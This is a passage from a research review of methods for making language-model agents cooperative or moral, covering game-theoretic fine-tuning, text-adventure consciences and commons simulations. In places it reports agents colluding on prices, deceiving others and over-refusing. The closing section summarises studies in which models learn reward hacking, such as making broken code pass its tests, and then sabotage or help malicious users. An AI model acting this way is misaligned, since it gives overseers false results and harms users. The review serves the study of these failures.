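A third approach skips the reward during training and teaches the model by example. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the reasoning and choices of two idealised players. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff. *Homo moralis* also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does, an idea from Kant's ethics. In the standard form, which the economists Alger and Weibull introduced, a player using strategy x against a partner using y maximises

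(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π is the player's own payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much morality counts. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *homo moralis* gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 − 3κ for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 3κ for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It therefore cooperates in both cases if κ is above one third. The partner's payoff never enters the calculation, which separates this preference from a utilitarian reward.

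Lu and colleagues trained the models on examples from economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, then tested them on quite different tasks. In one, based on the Moral Machine experiment about self-driving cars, the selfish and moral models both favoured saving more lives. The selfish model's willingness to buy a car that followed this principle fell when the buyer's family would be at risk, while the moral model's preference stayed the same whoever was in the car.

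In the other, the models set prices for two competing sellers over repeated rounds. The table compares their prices with the Nash equilibrium price.

| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without this training | Highest prices, near the monopoly level | Slightly above equilibrium |
| *Homo economicus* | Moderately above equilibrium | At equilibrium |
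| *Homo moralis* | Above equilibrium, but the lowest of the three | Well below equilibrium |

The two models differed in both tests, which are much less like the training games than another payoff table would be. This is better evidence than the matrix game results that a trained preference can affect behaviour outside those games. The study also covered safety benchmarks for bias, false statements, unnecessary refusals and resistance to harmful requests.

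But it is odd that the moral model priced below equilibrium, because the formula implies prices above it. If κ is above zero and π is a seller's profit, *homo moralis* cares about what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. Perhaps the model learned something closer to the everyday meaning of "moral", which includes not overcharging customers. This would support the argument that language helps a lesson carry over to new settings, but a designer couldn't then use the formula to predict how the model would behave there.

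### Larger models, more players and hidden information

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) reran Tennant and colleagues' method on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, rewarding them with the game payoff plus a deontological term at a weight of 0.5. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, already cooperated in over 95% of rounds before training, so the moral term almost never applied. In one version of the training, it applied to 10 of 3,040 responses. Training on a prisoner's dilemma may therefore have little effect on a model that already cooperates.

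Singh tested the models on 30 short stories. Each story had four possible actions, which Singh's research group had rated for harm, deception and similar faults. The models also answered 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement.

| Model and training | Fault score in stories (lower is better) | Accuracy on ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, untrained | 0.048 | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, game payoff only | 0.046 | 77.5% |
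| Gemma-2-27B, moral term added | 0.035 | 66.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 0.050 | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, game payoff only | 0.083 | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, moral term added | 0.072 | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.086 | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, game payoff only | 0.069 | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moral term added | 0.065 | 63.0% |

Adding the moral term gave all three models a slightly better story score than training on the payoff alone, but a difference of about 0.01 over 30 stories could easily be chance. The largest model's drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because Singh found that it came from changed answers and not from garbled text. By this benchmark, moral training on a game made the model's moral judgements worse. The training also made this model more resistant to prompts that pressed it to behave badly, although some of those prompts still worked.

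No published study yet appears to train a language model on a moral reward with many players or hidden information. The nearest work on larger groups, *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses imitation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members argue and then vote. The training examples came from a stronger model, and the researchers kept only those that argued for cooperation on principle, whatever the opponents had done. Placing one trained agent among four ordinary teammates raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game with unfamiliar stories. When the trained agent could vote but not argue, cooperation reached only 38%, so most of its influence came from persuasion.

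They then put the trained model, unchanged, into Sugarscape, a 20×20 gridworld where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent can see at most six cells away and meets others in pairs to trade, and either side can break an agreed deal. Although the prompts cast every agent as an exploiter, 91.5% of encounters between trained agents led to a completed trade, compared with 21.6% for the original model. About 85% of the trained agents died of old age, compared with 13% of those using the original model.

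This test comes close to the experiment missing from the gridworld literature, because it ran a policy from a small game, without further training, in a larger world with many agents and limited views. However, all 100 agents were copies of the same model, so none interacted with a different model. Trade also benefits both sides, so much of the improvement may have required honesty and competent bargaining more than sacrifice. Because the training examples excluded retaliation, agents like these might fare badly among other models that break their deals.

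Researchers have so far used reinforcement learning in hidden-role games for purposes other than moral training. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that this training changes social behaviour in ways that depend on the reward. The models became especially good at inferring hidden roles from public discussion and predicting others' decisions, which would help a manipulative agent as much as a considerate one.

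*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied a game in which each agent must choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can help by finding out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up a reward of its own. Malenfant had a model, Muse Spark 1.1, repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise a score that combined individual rewards and team success, minus the fees. Half of the score depended on everyone choosing correctly, though it was not a moral reward.

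The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents paying to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the practice games, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the agents could avoid it without anyone's help. Their results in the original game made them look perfectly cooperative, but their success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

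Malenfant's remedy was to score agents on pairs of games that look identical but have different unsafe options. No visible pattern can give the right answer in both, so an agent has to check. The method credits a check only for the improvement it causes, much like the difference rewards used for large groups. Models optimised this way kept checking under all three patterns, although the smaller ones often failed to use what their partners had found.

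## Story games, simulated societies and deployed agents

Researchers have also tested moral behaviour in settings more realistic than matrix games or small gridworlds. These include text adventures, simulated communities that live off a shared resource, and coding tasks like those AI companies use to train their models. None of the agents in these tests was trained on a moral reward in a gridworld, so the results apply to such rewards only by analogy. They show how far moral judgement and conduct from other sources carried over to new situations, and which changes disrupted them.

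### A conscience for text adventures

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "open the door", and the game awards points for progress. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 of these games into a test of moral behaviour called Jiminy Cricket. A team of students spent six months reading the games' source code, over 400,000 lines, and marking everything morally significant. They gave each harmful act a severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3.

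The games' own rewards often conflict with these labels. When human experts played for the full score, 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral.

The agent in the experiments had two parts. A language model suggested possible commands, and a second network learned by reinforcement learning to estimate how many points each command would eventually lead to. Hendrycks and colleagues added an artificial conscience, a separate language model that they had trained to judge short descriptions of everyday behaviour from the ETHICS benchmark. If the conscience flags a command as immoral, the agent lowers its estimate Q of that command's value:

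Q′ = Q − 10

The penalty is so large that it amounts to a ban. The researchers used the games' moral labels only for scoring, so the conscience was not trained on the games.

For comparison, they instead added a moral term to the reward, which deducted 0.5 points for each action the conscience flagged. They also ran both designs with perfect moral judgement, using the games' labels in place of the conscience. The immorality score in the table is the total severity of an agent's harmful acts in one episode.

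| Agent | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral component | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Moral term in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Separate conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Moral term in the reward, perfect judgement | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Separate conscience, perfect judgement | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The separate conscience reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper also gives a figure of 64%, which doesn't match its results. Moral judgement learned from everyday examples therefore helped somewhat in unfamiliar games.

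However, two of the 25 games account for about half of the improvement, and in one of those, *Starcross*, the agent finished with fewer points than it started with, on average. In three games, the agent with the conscience behaved worse than the one without. All the agents completed less than 4% of the remaining game on average. The human experts, who finished the games, had an immorality score of 14.12, so an agent that got further would probably face more situations where progress requires doing harm.

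The comparison with the moral reward term also favours the conscience. An agent can still choose an action that carries a deduction of 0.5 points, while a deduction of 10 from Q effectively bans the action. A larger moral weight might have narrowed the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward term has a lasting advantage because it can reflect an action's actual consequences. The conscience scores a command in advance and without its context. For the command "take lantern", its only input is "I take lantern", which doesn't show whether the lantern belongs to somebody.

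They also tried a utilitarian conscience, which scored how pleasant a situation was. It was less effective overall, with an immorality score of 2.44, but it allowed fewer acts of the highest severity (0.040 per episode, compared with 0.054). The better choice therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about the number of harmful acts or the worst ones.

### Steering an agent that has already learned to play

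MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger collection of 134 text games with over 572,000 scenarios. The player chooses from a list of actions, and labels record whether each one involves deception, killing, stealing and so on. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the games to test whether a moral component could steer agents that had learned to play only for points.

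Researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of wrongdoing on one set of games and tested the classifiers on ten others. They trained a new reinforcement learning agent in each test game, so the experiment tests whether the classifiers transfer to unfamiliar games but not whether an agent's policy does.

The method, called test-time policy shaping, mixes two sets of probabilities. The trained agent's estimates of the points give a probability P_task(a) for each action a. The classifier gives a second probability, P_moral(a), which is higher for actions that seem less likely to involve the wrongdoing. The steered agent then follows

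π(a) = (1 − α)·P_task(a) + α·P_moral(a)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the moral component counts. No retraining is necessary.

Suppose a guard blocks a door, and the trained agent would kill him with probability 0.8. The classifier labels this as killing and gives it a probability of 0.02. With α = 0.5, the steered agent kills the guard with probability 0.41. Even if the classifier gave the killing a probability of zero, this would only fall to 0.4. Like a moral weight, α sets a trade-off, and it can't express a prohibition unless it is 1, when the trained agent no longer affects which action is chosen.

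The next table shows the results for the ten games. An agent that acts at random scores 100 for violations. Each steered agent targeted one kind of behaviour, so the points and total violations are averages over several agents. The deception column covers the agents that targeted deception. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the classifiers in reverse, to steer agents towards wrongdoing.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
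|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered away from wrongdoing, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 |
| Steered towards wrongdoing, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 108 | 111 |
| Steered away from wrongdoing, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 71 |
| Steered towards wrongdoing, α = 0.8 | 14.4 | 110 | 159 |
| Conscience active during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Steering agents away from wrongdoing reduced total violations by more than a third, but steering them towards it reduced the total almost as much, from 162 to about 110. The classifiers' moral judgement therefore can't explain most of the reduction. More likely, mixing in any second signal disrupts an agent's pursuit of points. These games often tie points to unethical actions, so an agent that plays almost at random achieves less and also does less harm.

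The deception scores are better evidence that moral judgement carried over. At α = 0.8, agents steered away from deception had a deception score of 71, while agents steered towards it had a score of 159. Both earned similar points in the games. Because reversing the classifiers changed the deception score, they must have recognised deception in games they had not been trained on.

They also raised many false alarms. On average they caught about 90% of real cases, but the reported scores imply that only about one in nine choices flagged as killing involved any killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they think missing a violation is worse than being too careful. A deployed agent with this many false alarms could refuse a lot of harmless work.

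The agent in the second-last row was trained with Pan and colleagues' original approach, in which a conscience penalises harmful actions while the agent is learning the game. It had about as few violations as the agents steered with α = 0.2, but kept 93% of the points, compared with their 65%. Training with a conscience lets an agent look for other ways to earn points. If the conscience is added only after training, the agent has learned only a way of playing that includes harmful actions, and steering it away from them leads it into scenes it knows less well.

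So a separate moral component seems to carry over better than a policy, but only in the sense that a classifier gave useful judgements in new games, while every agent had to learn each game from scratch. As with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learned reward, judging single actions is easier than finding a whole course of action. An agent with good judgements still has to work out how to do its job without causing harm, and the agent that did so best had trained in the game where it was tested.

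A separate component is also easy to remove or reverse. When Mujtaba and colleagues ran the deception classifier in reverse on agents trained with a conscience, the agents' deception score rose from 98 to 162, above the score of agents trained for points alone.

### When honesty costs money

A language model can already judge many situations described in words, so it might not need a separate conscience. Companies train their chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the models usually give decent answers to moral questions. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine such models, with no further training, also act decently when doing so lowers their payoff.

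The simulation MoralSim retells the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game as business stories. In one story, the model runs a company that develops a language model, and can train it on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. If there are 100 new users in a month and two companies both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, the public finds out and each gets only 30. In another story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the third, competing manufacturers can pay more to avoid harming the environment.

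The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. In some versions, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The table shows the cooperation rates of five of the nine models, with and without a moral story.

| Model | Neutral story | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
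| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when the choice had a moral meaning, which gives some support to the idea that language helps moral behaviour carry over. But the payoffs in each game still led even the most cooperative model to choose the selfish option about a quarter of the time. All nine were also less moral when their survival was at stake. Rewording the prompts changed the cooperation rates of two models by only about 2 percentage points on average, so the choice of words probably doesn't explain the results, at least for those two.

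The two lowest-scoring models both reason at length before answering, but so does o3-mini, which came in the middle with 46.9%. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly reports that stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation in earlier public-goods and coordination experiments.

A higher score doesn't always mean better behaviour. A model that played tit-for-tat would score only about 50%, since one of its two opponents always defected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8% and came closest to this pattern, matching its opponent's previous move 76% of the time. It may be reasonable to refuse to share earnings honestly with a business partner who has been cheating.

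In the privacy story, retaliation is much harder to defend, because the users suffer for what the rival company did. The norm "do not defect against a cooperator" would still allow it, since the users aren't players. The sum of the two companies' payoffs would also leave the users out. Moral terms designed for two-player games don't account for third parties, who are often the people most at risk in realistic work. Most models cooperated least in the privacy story and most in the contract story, where cheating hurts the partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the players are competitors in the privacy story and partners in the contract story.

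### Sharing a lake

MoralSim has two players who can't talk to each other. It grew out of GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to study larger groups whose members can talk. Five language model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. From a full lake, the group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

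Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and on two equivalent stories about a pasture and a polluted river. Most groups destroyed the resource within a few months. The best model, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. That figure fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four agents that had had three months to establish a norm. In some runs, the others talked the newcomer into taking less. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more.

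The failures may have come mainly from a lack of skill rather than from greed. The researchers separately tested whether each model could choose a sustainable catch on its own, and the results accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. A model that can't predict the consequences of overfishing will overfish even if its goal is to benefit the whole group. The same distinction between a lost skill and a wrong goal matters in gridworlds, and a moral reward would help only with a wrong goal.

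The same doubt applies to a remedy based on *homo moralis*'s question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But that amount was the largest sustainable catch, so the agents may have done better because they no longer had to calculate it themselves.

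Newer models do much better on the basic problem. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a similar task with a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles each round. Five of the six models in the table kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but can take no more than the usual limit of $30. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, only the king can see the size of the pool, and it can lie about it. The same model played all four roles. The table shows the share of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted.

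| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 shared the pool well among equals, but groups with a GPT-5 king lasted fewer than four rounds on average. The payoff rules were the same in both cases. Every $3 that an agent takes is worth 1 point to it, and every $4 left in the pool is worth 1 point to each of the four agents. An agent that takes an extra dollar therefore gains a twelfth of a point in that round, while each of the others loses a quarter of a point. The two cases differed in how much the agent could take and in whether the others could make up for it by taking less.

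A king who ruins the pool early also loses future income, so these collapses look like bad planning as well as greed. A patient, selfish king would protect the pool until the last round and then empty it. In surviving runs of GPT-4o and o3, the king took little at first and a large share at the end, so GPT-4o's perfect record is weak evidence of goodwill, even though its groups did far better than GPT-5's.

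These results suggest that an agent's behaviour when trained among equals is a poor predictor of how it will treat others once it has power over them. Agents in the larger gathering game differed in efficiency, but none controlled the others' food supply. A designer who expected to deploy an agent with special access or authority would need to include that advantage in training.

### Deciding who has to leave

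*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses the lake scenario again and lets the agents make their own laws. Five agents each need seven fish a round. They propose rules as short computer programs, preview the effects, and vote. Rules that pass take effect automatically and can limit catches, redistribute fish or expel a member. Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A run counted as a success if the community lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled someone.

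When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a second version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. The success rate in this version was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

Expelling one agent in time would have saved the other four. About 17% of all proposals would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed, partly because of self-interest. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion rules it had written 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen itself.

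To see what else affected the vote, Rehm kept one law fixed and changed what voters saw. The law passed in 8% of votes when the preview named an agent who would have to leave immediately, and in 55% when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Voters were much less willing to expel an agent they could identify, though they may also have had some reason to prefer the delay, since the crisis might never come. Letting them read the whole program didn't remove the difference.

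It isn't obvious which vote was moral. A reward based on total welfare would favour expelling one agent to save four, but a norm-based reward might penalise any expulsion, or only expulsion without a fair procedure. The voters gave some weight to procedure, since a note saying that expulsion required due process discouraged them more than one saying that the expelled agent would die.

The votes were worryingly easy to change. Adding a single sentence to the prompt, such as one stressing duty to the community, could raise the share of agents that approved their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. Across five versions of the prompt, approval varied by at most 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Testing the agents only without scarcity would therefore have missed most of the effect of the wording.

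Two changes each raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5%. Letting the models reason at length led them to pass more expulsions, and all eleven successful communities had expelled someone. Giving the community a reserve of 100 fish at the start, which the agents still had to vote to share out, also led to eleven successes, but all five agents stayed in ten of them. Designers may therefore get better behaviour by making a situation less desperate, without changing the agents.

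### From conversation to computer work

Deployed agents increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer, such as writing and running code. Most safety training has taken place in conversations, so developers need to know whether its effects carry over to these tasks.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about reward hacking, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real products. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended, for example by making a broken program pass its tests. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

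The model then received safety training with ordinary conversational prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved much as before in agentic tasks, even though it could understand both. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it didn't learn to associate cheating with bad character.

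The success of more varied training fits the evidence from CoinRun, where the agent learned what the reward was for from a few levels with a misplaced coin. If all the safety training takes place in conversation, "behave well" and "behave well in a conversation" earn the same reward. The same ambiguity remains if an agent encounters a moral reward term only on a board or only in a payoff table.

Other researchers have found that cheating spreads much less. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that rewarded cheating, without first giving them documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, mainly those that resembled the training tasks or made it obvious how the score worked. The effect was smaller outside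 coding. The researchers found essentially no change on a broad set of tests for other misbehaviour, including sabotage and MACHIAVELLI.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general desire for reward or a bad character. They also report that when the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models in 2026, the models cheated consistently but misbehaved in other ways only sometimes.

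It isn't clear why the results differ. Earlier exposure to text about reward hacking may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of bad behaviour, so rewarding one of them affects its character more widely. The training in the later study may also have been too short or too narrow, as Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge.

The disagreement leaves it unclear how widely a moral reward would change behaviour. If rewarding a model for cheating can leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged, rewarding it for cooperation might teach it only a few cooperative habits for situations like those in training. If narrow rewards more typically change behaviour widely, as in the Anthropic result, a moral reward might produce good conduct well beyond its own game. This second possibility is more speculative, because bad behaviour may spread more easily than good.

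Yudelson and Ivanov also told a model, partway through training, never to cheat. Cheating fell briefly, then returned because the training still rewarded it. An instruction to behave morally is therefore unlikely to last through further training that rewards immoral behaviour, so designers would have to change the reward as well.

All of these coding experiments test one model at a time, so they can't show how several such agents would behave together.
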